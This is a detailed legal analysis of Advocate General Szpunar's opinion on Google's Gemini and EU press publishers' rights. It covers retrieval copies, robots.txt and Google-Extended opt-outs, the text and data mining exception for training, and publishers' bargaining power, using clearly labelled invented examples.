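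With retrieval, the provider has the article's text at hand when the model writes the answer, so software can compare the two before the user sees anything. The provider can also instruct the model to report the facts in a new order and leave out the article's jokes and images. A simple comparison of words would catch the near-verbatim answer, but catching the retelling would take something closer to an editor's judgment, perhaps from a second model that looks for similarities in structure. A court would have to decide how much of this to expect, and how many failures to tolerate before it stopped calling the measures effective. Those questions could decide more cases than the definition of copying.

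At point 238, Szpunar remarks that Google seems to have appropriate measures. If the Hungarian court agrees, Like Company will have to show that copying is inherent in Google's business model, which is the harder argument to win. Google would also not be responsible for an isolated answer that met the test for reproduction, because its measures usually work. A user acting privately would not be responsible either.

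But the remark is guidance on facts that the Hungarian court still has to establish. Like Company's claim covers June 2023 to May 2024, and Gemini was still called Bard for part of that time. Only the measures Google had in place during the claim period count. Google knows what they were, and Like Company will probably have to ask the court to make Google disclose them.

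## Consent, technical barriers and publishers' control over retrieval

Publishers would rather keep Gemini from retrieving their articles than rely on the filters Google chooses for its answers. Szpunar's interpretation gives them less power to prevent retrieval than they want. Under it, a publisher can refuse retrieval by putting up an effective technical barrier. Without one, a chatbot may generally fetch the article, and the publisher can object only to what the answer copies.

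### The copies behind an answer

If a user asks Gemini when the last ferry leaves Nádfalva, the invented village from the earlier example, Google's software may copy the local paper's article several times before the user sees any of the answer.

By the time a user asks a question, a program called a crawler, or bot, has probably visited the page and stored its text in Google's search index. The service either takes the article from that index or requests the page again from the paper's server. It then loads the text into memory, usually cuts it into passages, and adds the most relevant ones to the model's input along with the question. The resulting copies may last a fraction of a second or, in the index, for months.

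The reproduction right extends to temporary copies, so it can cover text held in a machine's memory even if no human reads it. Advocate General Szpunar accepts that retrieval may involve such copies, which he calls "technical reproductions", but he does not think a provider always needs permission for them.

On Rijo's reading of the opinion, a publisher's control over retrieval depends on how the chatbot reached the page. If it got around a paywall or a block on bots, the copies count towards infringement, so the provider can infringe the publisher's right even if the answer contains only facts. If the page was open, the provider can make the copies without permission, and the publisher's claim depends on the answer. The competition law scholar Schrepel (2026) reads the opinion the same way in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*.

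Google relies on the exception for temporary copies, under which the same kind of copy can require permission in one case and not in another. The exception covers copying that is transient or incidental, forms an essential part of a technical process, serves a lawful use and has no economic significance of its own. In its second Infopaq ruling, in 2012, the Court of Justice held that copying newspaper articles with software to help people write summaries was a lawful use even without the publishers' permission, because neither EU nor Danish law restricted the writing of summaries. In 2014, in a case about the media monitoring service Meltwater, the court applied the exception to the copies a browser makes when someone reads a web page. But in *Filmspeler* (2017), it refused to apply the exception to people who streamed films from pirate sources.

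When a chatbot fetches an openly available article to report its facts, the situation looks much like the one in Infopaq. The comparison is weaker for the copy in Google's index, which is neither short-lived nor incidental. The publisher allowed Google to make that copy for search, but may never have agreed to its use in Gemini.

### Open pages and implied consent

Leaving a newspaper article open to readers or allowing search engines to index it is not the same as permitting its reuse in a chatbot's answer. According to Schrepel, Szpunar describes a bargain at point 159 in which websites let search engines crawl their pages in return for traffic.

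Google treats an openly accessible page as consent to reuse, and courts have accepted similar arguments from it before. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a writer sued in Nevada over the copies of his stories in Google's cache. The court found an implied licence because he knew that a tag would keep his pages out of the cache and chose not to use it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 2010, when an artist objected to thumbnails of her pictures in Google's image search.

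The Court of Justice has been stricter. In *Soulier and Doke* (2016), which concerned a French scheme for digitising out-of-print books, it accepted that authors can consent implicitly, but only under narrow conditions. Someone must actually have informed the author of the future use and of how to prohibit it. Google would struggle to show this for the dolphin article, which Like Company published in July 2023, before Google announced Google-Extended, its control for refusing AI uses, that September.

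At point 227, Schrepel reports, Szpunar notes that the bots that collect pages for chatbots do not differ fundamentally from those that index them for search, and that Google uses the same bots for both. Blocking them "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines". A publisher may therefore leave its site open to Google's bots to stay in the search results, whatever it thinks of Gemini.

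The plaintiff in *Field* could have used a tag that removed the cached copy of his page but left the page in search, so his failure to use it was decent evidence that he didn't mind the caching. A publisher's silence is much weaker evidence of consent when refusing might remove its pages from search results.

The rejection of implied consent matters most when an answer copies too much. If Szpunar had accepted Google's argument, Google could have defended even a near-verbatim copy of the ferry article by pointing out that the newspaper had no paywall. But a provider needs permission only for acts that the right covers, so Gemini could still fetch the open article and report the date of the last boat without the newspaper's consent.

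*Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) describes "search-only" contracts that some publishers have added to their website terms. These publishers intend to bill AI companies that scrape the pages anyway and sue those that don't pay. Such terms should defeat any claim of implied consent, but they are less likely to make the retrieval copies count under Szpunar's test, because a contract term is not a technical measure. A publisher might have a separate claim for breach of contract if it can show that the company running the bot accepted the terms.

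### When a barrier counts

The test on access covers more than paywalls. The Court of Justice of the European Union describes the relevant measures as effective measures that restrict either access to a publication or its extraction (scraping). A site that is free for human readers can therefore still block bots. According to Schrepel's summary, Szpunar justifies this at point 234 by arguing that chatbots that get around such restrictions threaten publishers and add little value.

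If a newspaper's server recognises a chatbot's crawler and refuses to send it the page, a company that disguises the crawler as an ordinary browser has clearly got around the block.

Paywalled articles can be a harder case than they seem, because many publishers let Google's crawler through the paywall so that the articles still appear in search. If Google passed that text to Gemini, the publisher would argue, with some justification, that it had opened the paywall only for search. Szpunar's view of implied consent supports that argument, but Google could reply that it didn't circumvent anything because the publisher let its crawler in.

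The most disputed measure is robots.txt, a text file in which a website lists unwanted bots and the pages they should not fetch. Websites have used it since 1994. Bots are expected to obey the file, but it cannot stop them from fetching the pages anyway. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, a US law firm, writes in *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free?* that the file has become central to protecting online content and negotiating AI licences.

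If "effective" has its usual meaning in EU copyright law, robots.txt is a poor fit because any bot can ignore the file. Under Directive 2001/29, a technical measure is effective when the rightholder controls the use of a work through an access control or protection process that achieves its aim, such as encryption or scrambling. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass when he rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's argument against OpenAI that the file was an effective technical measure under US law.

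There are also reasons to count it. At point 227, Szpunar mentions robots.txt alongside "other measures designed to block those bots", which suggests that he regards it as a way of blocking them. (He was explaining why an open page doesn't amount to consent, though, and may not have meant to settle what counts as effective.)

Google would also find it awkward to call robots.txt a mere request. In its dispute with SerpApi, which scrapes Google's search results, Google accuses the company of flouting "access restrictions" that websites convey to bots through the file, according to *Fakery, free-riding and the fight for SERP data*, a post on The IPKat. In a statement to the World Intellectual Property Organization, Google called robots.txt an industry standard and said search engines had a long history of respecting such "technical rights reservations".

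Creative Commons complains in *Key Issues* (2026), a list of points for a European Commission consultation, that there is no agreed standard for opting out and that existing tools such as robots.txt are not respected. A court could take this as evidence that robots.txt is ineffective. But if a measure lost legal protection because it was widely ignored, the companies that ignored robots.txt would benefit from doing so.

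Under the directive's definition, a line in robots.txt probably isn't enough by itself. Until the judges rule otherwise, a publisher that wants to be safe should also set its server to refuse the bot.

### What Google's controls switch off

Google says it already provides controls for publishers who want to refuse consent. Whether these controls are adequate depends on which one a publisher uses and which Google product it wants to avoid.

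Google-Extended is the most relevant control for the Gemini chatbot. It is a name that a publisher can list in robots.txt, not a separate crawler. Google's ordinary crawler still collects the page, but Google undertakes not to use it for certain purposes. In 2025, Google's documentation for site owners said these were training future Gemini models and grounding answers in the Gemini app with pages from the search index. It also said that the setting did not affect whether a site appeared in Google Search or how high it ranked.

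The table sets out the main controls as Google documented them in 2025.

| Control | What it switches off | Retrieval | Cost in Google Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended in robots.txt | Training of future Gemini models; grounding in the Gemini app | Covers the Gemini app, but not AI Overviews or AI Mode | None, according to Google |
| "Nosnippet" or "max-snippet" | All or part of the preview text in search results; use of that text in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Covers AI Overviews and AI Mode | The listing loses some or all of its preview |
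| "Noindex" | The page's place in Google Search | Covers AI Overviews and AI Mode | The page disappears from the results |
| Blocking Googlebot in robots.txt | Google's crawling of the page for search | Deprives Google's AI features of the page's text | At best, a bare link without a description |

On this description, a publisher could refuse the use that Like Company complains about and stay in search. That supports Google more than point 227 might suggest. Szpunar is right that blocking the bots themselves may damage a site's display in search, but Google-Extended was meant to avoid that. The argument about implied consent still fails, since a publisher that hasn't used the control may not know about it. Publishers also have to trust Google to keep its word, because they cannot see what Google does with a page after collecting it.

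Google's answer is much weaker for AI features in search, where publishers who use the older controls lose some or all of their search listing. When the UK's competition authority consulted on new requirements for these controls, Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* called the topic complex because it can affect "how websites get found in Search". Google has since produced an opt-out for AI search. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that the European Commission sent publishers a questionnaire, due on 28 August 2026, to help establish whether the opt-out is enough.

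Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage* argues for the simpler arrangement of separate Google crawlers for search and for AI, so that a publisher could block one and admit the other. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots and so has an interest in the outcome, but it can quote the UK authority's view that publishers have "no realistic option" except to let Google crawl their pages for search. Separate crawlers would also let a publisher enforce its refusal on its own server instead of relying on Google to honour it.

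According to KIberblick, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to honour a newer joint robots.txt signal against AI training, but it does not cover retrieval for grounding. A publisher could use the signal to keep an article out of future training and still find the article's contents in a chatbot's answer.

### Whether an exclusive right should depend on a barrier

The European Publishers Council worries that part of Szpunar's interpretation will weaken publishers' control over how AI services use their journalism. If it has retrieval in mind, its objection starts from a sound premise. Article 15 gives publishers an exclusive right, and the holder of such a right normally decides in advance who may use the material.

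The Council also needs retrieval to be a use of the publication, and Szpunar agrees that it is. The Council then has to show that his interpretation makes publishers depend on technical barriers. They do depend on barriers to control retrieval, because a publisher that objects to a chatbot reading its open articles has no claim over the retrieval copies unless the chatbot got around a barrier. But a publisher with no barrier can still sue over an answer that reuses too much of an article's form of expression.

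The last premise is that publishers who use technical barriers lose visibility in search. Blocking Googlebot plainly has this effect, but using Google-Extended does not, if it works as Google describes. The Council's objection is therefore stronger for AI Overviews and AI Mode than for the chatbot in this case.

The court's earlier decisions support both sides. In *Renckhoff*, the case about the school and the photograph, the judges thought it mattered little that the photographer had not restricted how internet users could use his picture. They added that exercising his right could not depend on a formality. That principle comes from copyright and may not fully apply to the press publishers' right, but it fits the Council's position well.

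*VG Bild-Kunst* (2021) fits Szpunar's reasoning better. It concerned websites that display someone else's image in a frame on their own page. The court held that a rightholder who wants to limit consent to this has to use effective technical measures, because ordinary internet users could not otherwise easily tell whether the rightholder objected. However, framing is a form of linking that leaves the image on the original site, whereas a chatbot that fetches an article makes a copy, as the school did in *Renckhoff*.

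The best reply to the Council is Szpunar's point that publishers should have no monopoly over the news. A journalist at a rival newspaper can read the ferry story and report the closure in her own words, but a computer has to copy the story to process it. If every such copy needed permission, a publisher could stop a chatbot from retrieving a fact that the law leaves free for everyone. Szpunar avoids this by treating copies from open pages as harmless and examining the chatbot's output.

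This is a convincing reason to let chatbots report facts, but a less convincing one to disregard a publisher that has clearly told bots not to access its site. According to KIberblick, Szpunar accepts robots.txt, and Google-Extended in particular, as a way to opt out of training. If robots.txt does not count as an effective measure, a publisher could refuse training with a line of text but would need a working barrier to refuse retrieval, even though retrieval is more likely to lose it a reader that day.

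The concern about uncertainty in *VG Bild-Kunst* is also weaker here. A person who frames a picture may not know what its owner wants, but a bot can check robots.txt instantly. The judges could resolve much of the difficulty by treating a clear, machine-readable refusal of retrieval as an effective measure. Facts would remain free, and a chatbot could still get them from any publisher that had not refused. However, an exclusive story might stay out of chatbots' answers until another outlet reported it, giving its publisher a brief head start close to the monopoly Szpunar wants to avoid.

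### *Meta Platforms Ireland*

The Council could also point to *Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-797/23), a recent judgment that it welcomed as confirming publishers' right to refuse. Meta had challenged an Italian law that lets AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, set fair compensation when a publisher and an online service cannot agree on a price for the online use of press publications.

Szpunar was also the Advocate General in that case. In July 2025 he advised that member states may adopt measures to make publishers' rights effective, provided the measures do not undermine freedom of contract (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-797/23*, 2025). The Grand Chamber largely followed him and held that EU law does not necessarily rule out the Italian system.

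The judgment is compatible with the Advocate General's advice on Gemini. It deals with how publishers and online services agree terms for a use that needs permission, and freedom of contract includes the freedom to turn down an offer. A publisher could therefore refuse to license near-verbatim answers, whatever the price offered. But a right to refuse cannot settle the question in Like Company's case, which is whether a two-sentence answer that gives only facts needs a licence at all.

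The Advocate General's two opinions are harder to reconcile on revenue sharing. SCL's *Advocate General delivers Opinion on fair compensation* reports that, in the Italian case, he said the publishers' right differs from ordinary copyright and aims to set conditions for using publications and to secure publishers a fair share of online services' revenues. Under his advice on Gemini, a company could earn a lot from factual answers and share none of it with publishers. He could reply that publishers are entitled to a share only of revenue from uses the right covers.

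The Italian law also has a provision closer to the Council's complaint about search. It bars an online service from reducing the visibility of a publisher's content in search results while the two are negotiating. Article 15 contains no such ban. A similar rule for AI licences would stop Google from demoting a publisher during a dispute over Gemini, but it would not help a publisher that had disappeared from search because it blocked Google's bot.

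## Training and the text and data mining exception

Google welcomed Advocate General Szpunar's view that EU law generally permits AI training. He gave this view in addressing two questions that he advises the judges not to answer.

### Why Szpunar calls the questions hypothetical

The Court of Justice presumes that a national court's questions are relevant. It refuses to answer only if a question is plainly unrelated to the dispute, the problem is hypothetical, or the file lacks the facts needed for a useful answer. The test for refusal is strict, but Szpunar thinks the Court should refuse to answer both training questions.

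Szpunar's first reason is the lack of evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, although he presumes that the chatbot retrieved them. The user who asked about the dolphins named the website and the story, so a chatbot with web access could be expected to search for the article. The exchange is therefore very weak evidence of which texts Google had used to train the model.

Almost any publisher would struggle to fill that gap. According to KIberblick, Szpunar refers rightholders to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, if they want to check whether a developer respected their opt-out. The Act requires providers of large models to publish a summary of their training data, but that duty began only in August 2025, after the period in dispute. The European Commission's template also asks large developers to list only the top tenth of the web domains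 they scraped, by volume, so a local site about a lake could easily be in the dataset but not on the list.

His second reason is that training is not an "online use" of a press publication. Article 4 of the directive, which sets out the text and data mining exception, poses a difficulty for this view because it lists the press publishers' right among the rights to which the exception applies. If mining could never be an online use of a press publication, publishers would have no right for the exception to limit. The most likely reply is that some mining does form part of an online service. For example, a media monitoring company might analyse thousands of articles and show its customers how often each one mentions them. Such services could explain why Article 4 lists the publishers' right, even if training a language model falls outside Article 15.

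If the judges accept this second reason, it could hurt publishers more than the exception would. The exception has conditions, and publishers can opt out of it, but opting out would not let them use their press publishers' right against training if that right did not cover training at all. They could then object only as owners of copyright, which many of them acquire from their journalists by contract. Like Company claims no copyright in its articles, so it would have no claim over training even if it found its whole website in Google's dataset.

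### Training outside the EU

Google says it trained Gemini outside Hungary. Copyright and related rights are territorial, so copying is governed by the law of the country where it takes place. Training outside Hungary could still have taken place in the EU. If Google had trained the model in Finland, for example, Finland's implementation of the same directive would apply.

Training in the United States is harder for publishers to challenge. In a separate heading, Szpunar asks whether EU law "can confer protection" against training carried out elsewhere. In his heading on retrieval, he states that Article 15 may regulate Gemini's answers consistently with territoriality. The two situations differ because the answers reach readers in Hungary wherever Google keeps its servers.

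The ordinary territorial rule favours Google on training. During its 2025 trial against Stability AI in London, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the company had trained its image generator in the United Kingdom. So Like Company's warning about technology companies moving their servers was fair.

The AI Act removes part of that incentive. It requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and its preamble says this applies to any provider that sells in the EU, wherever the training took place. However, regulators enforce this duty, and it does not by itself entitle a Hungarian publisher to damages for copying in Iowa.

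### The copies made in training

Szpunar finds that training involves reproducing protected works. He discusses the stages before training and the training itself together, and then the trained model.

The early stages of training are fairly easy to classify as reproduction, because a developer has to copy texts many times to build and process a dataset. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* had likewise argued in 2025 that training may involve reproduction. The Commission said at the hearing that detecting patterns is not in itself reproduction. That is compatible with this view, because a computer has to copy a text before it can look for patterns in it.

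It is much harder to say whether the finished model is also a copy. Nobody can find a readable article by inspecting the model, but if it can repeat its training text, which engineers call memorisation, it must contain the information needed to do so in some form.

Courts have disagreed about whether AI models contain copies of the works used to train them. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine German songs, because simple prompts made the chatbot reproduce them. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it.

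Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that US law has the same difficulty. They predict that American courts will take a functional approach and treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work easily. They call this result "unsatisfying as a policy matter" but the most likely one under current law. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these disputes, though he had no clients in the field as of July 2026.) Under this approach, the same model could contain a copy of a famous song but not of the article about the dolphins, which was probably never repeated across the web as song lyrics are.

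Whether a model contains a copy of an article affects both of Google's main defences. If it does, installing the model on a server in Europe makes a copy in Europe, and having trained it abroad then helps Google little. The mining exception would also be less useful, because it lets a developer keep copies only for as long as text and data mining requires, and the mining is over by the time the model answers users' questions. The Munich court reasoned similarly. It accepted that the exception can cover building a dataset but held that it does not cover lyrics memorised in the model.

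### Why the mining exception applies

The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information, which "includes but is not limited to patterns, trends and correlations". Training fits this definition reasonably well, since it is an automated way of finding patterns in language.

Publishers can object that the EU legislature had a different kind of mining in mind. In 2019 the usual example was a researcher searching thousands of medical papers for a link between a drug and a side effect. The researcher wanted to learn something from the papers, not to produce more of them. A company that trains a chatbot wants it to write, and some of what it writes will compete with the texts it learned from.

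The objection has some historical merit, but the legislature has since addressed it. The duty to respect opt-outs in the 2024 AI Act refers to Article 4 of the copyright directive, a reference that would make little sense if Article 4 had nothing to do with training AI models. Szpunar also concludes that the exception generally covers training.

The exception does not make every kind of AI development lawful. *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI*, published by The IPKat in October 2025, argued that the exceptions themselves limit what developers can do without a licence. Szpunar's analysis is compatible with that view. Article 4 permits reproduction for mining but does not address giving the public access to a work, so a developer could train a model lawfully and still infringe through what the chatbot shows its users.

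### The three-step test

Szpunar also finds that the mining exception passes the three-step test from international copyright treaties. Several of his premises are claims about how the licensing market works, and Schrepel points out that the opinion cites no source for many of its claims about markets.

The first step limits exceptions to special cases. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel applied the same words to a US law that let bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying, and found the law too broad because it covered most of those businesses. The mining exception also seems broad, since it lets any company copy for profit and could cover most websites. However, it permits copying only for a single defined purpose and under certain conditions, and rightholders can opt out at will, which American songwriters could not do under the US law.

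Under the second step, the exception must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, meaning the ways owners usually make money from it. According to Schrepel, Szpunar accepts at point 122 that a market for training licences already exists. This appears to help publishers, because if AI companies pay some newspapers for training material, then selling such material seems to be a normal way of exploiting a newspaper.

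Developers can answer that this argument is circular. A newspaper can charge for training only if the law requires a licence, so its lost fees cannot show that the law should require one. Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, made this point in 2025 in a case that authors brought against Meta. In Europe, the opt-out provides a better answer, because a publisher that reserves its rights can refuse training or sell permission for it. The exception therefore leaves room for the market that Szpunar describes. Developers may also pay for things the exception does not give them, such as paywalled archives.

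Publishers also fear that a trained model will generate articles that compete with theirs. Szpunar observes at point 130 that copyright does not protect anyone against competition as such. A journalist who learns her trade by reading a rival newspaper may take its readers without owing it anything. The comparison may not hold for a model trained on many newspapers at once, but that question is more for legislators than for judges who have to apply the test.

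The third step forbids unreasonable harm to rightholders' legitimate interests. Szpunar accepts at point 135 that free training would reduce licensing revenue, so the issue is whether that harm is unreasonable. But he notes at point 137 that individual licensing would involve considerable transaction costs, namely those of finding owners, negotiating with them and administering the contracts.

Suppose the newspaper in Nádfalva, the invented village from the earlier examples, publishes 500 articles a year. If a developer would pay one cent to train on each article, the newspaper would earn €5, which is less than it would cost either side to write the contract. At the same rate, a newspaper group with ten million articles in its archive would receive €100,000, which easily justifies a negotiation.

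These figures are made up, but they show how Szpunar can be right that a market for licences exists and also that licensing everyone would be too expensive. The market exists mainly for large publishers. A rule requiring permission for everything would probably bring the village paper no money, since developers would leave its articles out. Opting out takes the paper little effort if it knows how, but it leaves the publisher responsible for acting, and the smallest publishers are the least likely to know what to do.

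A tariff could help them by having developers pay a standard rate to an organisation that divides the money among rightholders. Many European countries collect a similar levy on blank discs and phones because people use them to copy music. The village paper would get its €5 without a contract. According to Schrepel, Szpunar says at point 151 that a tariff may be preferable to individual licences where transaction costs are high.

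Article 4 contains no tariff, and the court could hardly set a rate and create a body to collect it. The remark is therefore more useful to legislators than to the court. It also weakens the argument that the exception does no unreasonable harm, because it suggests that the EU could permit training and still require payment for it. However, a tariff often replaces the right to refuse, and a large newspaper may prefer to keep its opt-out and negotiate.

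### What "publicly available" leaves out

Google's phrase "publicly available information" matches neither of the exception's two conditions, which are lawful access and the absence of an opt-out.

Suppose the Nádfalva paper publishes an article about the ferry on an open page and adds two lines to its robots.txt file that disallow Google-Extended across the whole site. Anyone can still read the article, and Google can still list the page in its search results. But because the paper has reserved its rights, Google cannot rely on the exception to train Gemini on the article.

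Article 4(3) of the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example of a suitable way to reserve rights in "content made publicly available online". The exception therefore uses a phrase close to Google's to describe material that owners may withhold from mining.

Lawful access differs from public availability. If a pirate site posts a copy of a subscribers-only investigation, anyone can read it, but a developer that takes it from there does not have lawful access. KIberblick reports that Advocate General Szpunar excludes obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and "shadow libraries" of copied books, and material that a developer obtained by getting around technical protection. A developer with a subscription, however, may have lawful access to an article that the public cannot read.

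Lawyers had hoped the case would clarify how a publisher must opt out. The directive requires rightholders to reserve their rights expressly and "in an appropriate manner". In December 2025, Gauci wrote in *AI and the redefinition of law in code* that the meaning of "appropriate" was before the Court of Justice.

Szpunar's answer is fairly generous to publishers. KIberblick reports that, besides robots.txt and Google-Extended, he would accept a reservation in a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. He considers common standards the ideal solution and thinks they are on the way.

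His view of terms of use depends on when the page was copied. An ordinary crawler in 2021 could not interpret a sentence such as "no part of this site may be used to train AI", but a language model now can easily. In December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg rejected a photographer's reliance on a similar sentence, because he had not shown that machines could read it when a research group copied his picture in 2021. A developer that copied the same page today would have a much weaker excuse. Publishers would still be safer using robots.txt as well, because nobody has settled how reliably a crawler must be able to interpret ordinary prose.

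Even a valid opt-out has practical limits. It does not remove an article from a model that has already been trained. It also usually applies to a website rather than to the article itself, so if the Nádfalva paper lets a regional news site republish the ferry story, a crawler may find it there without any reservation. And if the paper's file names only Google-Extended, other companies can argue that the paper has not reserved its rights against them.

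### How much weight the training analysis deserves

Commentators in November generally reported the direction of Szpunar's view correctly, but they differed in how much weight they gave it. KIberblick put "KI-Training ja" ("AI training yes") in its headline. The article is more careful, explaining that Szpunar considers the questions inadmissible and answers them only "for the sake of completeness", though it describes his answer as clear. A developer who read only the headline could be more confident than a provisional view justifies.

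Rijo called the opinion as a whole "a strong signal rather than the final word". That fits the advice on chatbot answers, which the judges will have to accept or reject, but it is too strong for training, which they may not address. Schrepel gets the emphasis right by reporting first that the questions on training should be declared inadmissible, and then that training would in principle fall under the exception.

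The parts of the analysis also deserve different weight. Szpunar's view that training is not an online use is one of his reasons for refusing to answer the questions, so the judges may well adopt it, although they could also refuse on the evidence alone. The result he proposes does not depend on his discussion of the exception and the three-step test. National courts may still find that discussion persuasive, because he has experience of copyright cases as an Advocate General and heard the arguments of Google, the Commission and several governments. But nobody had proved what Google copied, where it did so or whether the model memorised anything, and the answer could depend on each of those facts.

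Before the opinion, the European Copyright Society, a group of independent academics, published
its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the Request for Preliminary Ruling*, urging the Grand Chamber to be cautious. The society considered the publisher's complaint plausible but called the reference "factually murky" and warned that the consequences could be far-reaching. It also found the term "online use" ambiguous. In the published version of the *Comment*, it feared that "a rash decision" would push Europe towards an economy of licences, in which multinationals from outside Europe would rent out AI systems and creators would be no better off.

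Szpunar meets most of these concerns. He advises the judges not to rule on training without facts, and he gives "online use" a meaning that separates training from retrieval. His reading of the exception also avoids a general duty to buy licences, which the largest companies could afford most easily. He does less for creators, whose share of the money still depends on contracts or a future tariff. A strictly cautious Advocate General might have stopped after explaining why the questions were inadmissible, but Szpunar went on to discuss licensing markets even though nobody had shown that Google needed a licence. His discussion gives lower courts some guidance, but they may treat his provisional view as settled law.

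After the hearing in March, Guadamuz objected that Szpunar's questions confused training with what happens when a chatbot answers a user. The opinion largely resolves this objection, because Szpunar applies different rules to training and retrieval and advises the court to rule only on retrieval.

Training and output are harder to separate when the question is whether the trained model contains a copy. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to decide this by checking how easily someone can extract the text, as the Munich court did. Courts that use this test will have to look at a chatbot's answers to judge what happened in training. If a chatbot repeats an article without retrieving it, the publisher could then use the answer as evidence that the developer trained on the article and that the model still contains it. The songwriters in the Munich case had this kind of evidence, which Like Company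 lacked.

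## Whether publishers can bargain with Google

Szpunar expects publishers to be able to charge chatbot providers for content that his interpretation lets them withhold. At point 235, which Schrepel quotes, he writes that his interpretation "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position vis-à-vis chatbot providers", since chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately. This supports his view that the interpretation fairly balances the interests of publishers and AI companies. It also addresses a concern of Like Company's lawyer, who told the judges that the case could determine whether publishers keep any real bargaining power, according to Courthouse News.

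### The claim at point 235

Economists judge each side's bargaining position by its outside option, meaning what it can do if there is no deal. For example, a tenant with another flat lined up can refuse a rent increase that a tenant with nowhere else to go would have to pay.

Szpunar's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Chatbots need press publications to answer questions about the news accurately.
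2. A publisher can withhold its articles by blocking scraping, and can sue if an answer recognisably reuses them.
3. Publishers are therefore in a strong bargaining position.

The first premise is plausible for the press as a whole, since Gemini cannot report last night's council vote unless somebody covered it. But each publisher negotiates over its own articles, and Gemini may not need those of any particular publisher. The argument also assumes that a publisher can afford to refuse.

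A publisher's bargaining power comes mostly from blocking. The threat of a lawsuit adds less than it seems to, because Google can avoid one by having Gemini give only the facts.

### Schrepel's critique

In his article of 16 November, Schrepel tests the opinion's assumptions about the news market. He read all 239 points of the opinion and recorded each one in which Szpunar makes a claim in his own voice about matters such as prices, licensing, bargaining or traffic, along with any source he cited for it. A second coder did the same without seeing the first list, and Schrepel worked from a reconciled version of the two.

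He found 34 points with such premises, and 18 of them cite nothing. The others cite legal scholarship, earlier opinions, American rulings, studies, press reports and company blogs. Only one gives a figure, a marketing site's statistic on searches that end without a click, and Szpunar notes in a footnote that Google disputes it. None cites a competition authority, although Schrepel counts five that have examined dealings between Google and publishers since 2020.

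The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026), by the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais, calls the same opinion "extensively sourced". The opinion has 243 footnotes, by Rijo's count. Both descriptions can be right, because a legal opinion can cite case law thoroughly and still give no evidence for its claims about markets.

Schrepel concedes that lacking a source does not make a premise wrong, and says several of the unsourced premises are standard. His count also gives a passing remark the same weight as a central claim. He quotes all 34 passages in an audit, but part of the article is behind a paywall, so readers without a subscription cannot check some of the work.

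Schrepel's main objection, which does not depend on the count, is that point 227 of the Opinion undercuts point 235. At point 227, where Szpunar rejects implied consent, he accepts that blocking Google's bots may affect how a site appears in search. Schrepel argues that a publisher that blocks the chatbot risks losing the search engine that brings it most of its readers, whereas a chatbot company that loses one publisher can base its answers on the next. He concludes that only the chatbot company can wait.

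The first half of that objection is too strong for the Gemini chatbot, because Google says Google-Extended lets a publisher keep its pages out of the Gemini app without affecting how they appear in search. The objection fits AI Overviews and AI Mode better, at least until publishers know what they lose by using Google's newer opt-out. No opt-out affects the second half, because Google can still turn to another newspaper.

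Point 235 also concerns "chatbot providers" in general. OpenAI has no search engine on which European newspapers depend, so a publisher can block its bots without disappearing from Google's search results. Szpunar's claim is more convincing for companies like OpenAI than for Google.

### One newspaper alone and ten together

A constructed example shows how much depends on whether publishers act together. All the figures are invented.

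Suppose a country has ten similar newspapers. Google's AI answers about the country's news are worth €10 million a year to Google if it can use all ten, €9.9 million if one blocks it, and €2 million if all ten do. A newspaper that blocks Google loses €200,000 a year because it becomes harder to find in search.

Suppose the two sides split the benefit of a deal equally. At a price *p*, the newspaper is better off than if it had refused by *p* plus the loss it avoids. Google is better off by the loss it avoids minus *p*. Setting the two equal gives

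*p* = (Google's loss without a deal − the newspaper's loss without a deal) ÷ 2.

If one newspaper blocks Google by itself, Google loses €100,000 and the newspaper loses €200,000, which gives a price of minus €50,000. The newspaper would rather let Google use its articles for free than keep blocking. If all ten newspapers block Google together, Google loses €8 million and the newspapers lose €2 million in total. The price for the same articles is then €3 million, or €300,000 per newspaper.

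The last column of the table shows what happens if a working opt-out removes the penalty in search.

| | Google's loss without a deal | Price per newspaper if refusing costs it €200,000 | Price per newspaper if refusing costs it nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One newspaper blocks alone | €100,000 | −€50,000 | €50,000 |
| Ten newspapers block together | €8 million | €300,000 | €400,000 |

On these figures, a better opt-out is worth €100,000 to each newspaper, while acting together is worth €350,000. Regulators who focus on the opt-out may therefore be addressing the smaller part of the problem.

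Acting together is hard to keep up, though, because each newspaper is tempted to stay open to Google while the others block it. Suppose one of the ten does. Facts are free to use, so Gemini can take most of the news from that newspaper, and Google's answers are still worth €8 million. By blocking Google, the other nine now cost it only €2 million while losing €1.8 million themselves, and the price falls to about €11,000 each. The tenth could ask for millions, because without it the value of Google's answers would fall from €8 million to €2 million.

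Competition law is another obstacle, since it generally forbids competitors to agree on prices or boycotts. *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* (Singh and Scott Morton, 2025) assesses remedies for American publishers that include limited collective bargaining, finer control over AI use of their content, and rates set by a court or regulator. Danish publishers already negotiate with technology companies through a joint body.

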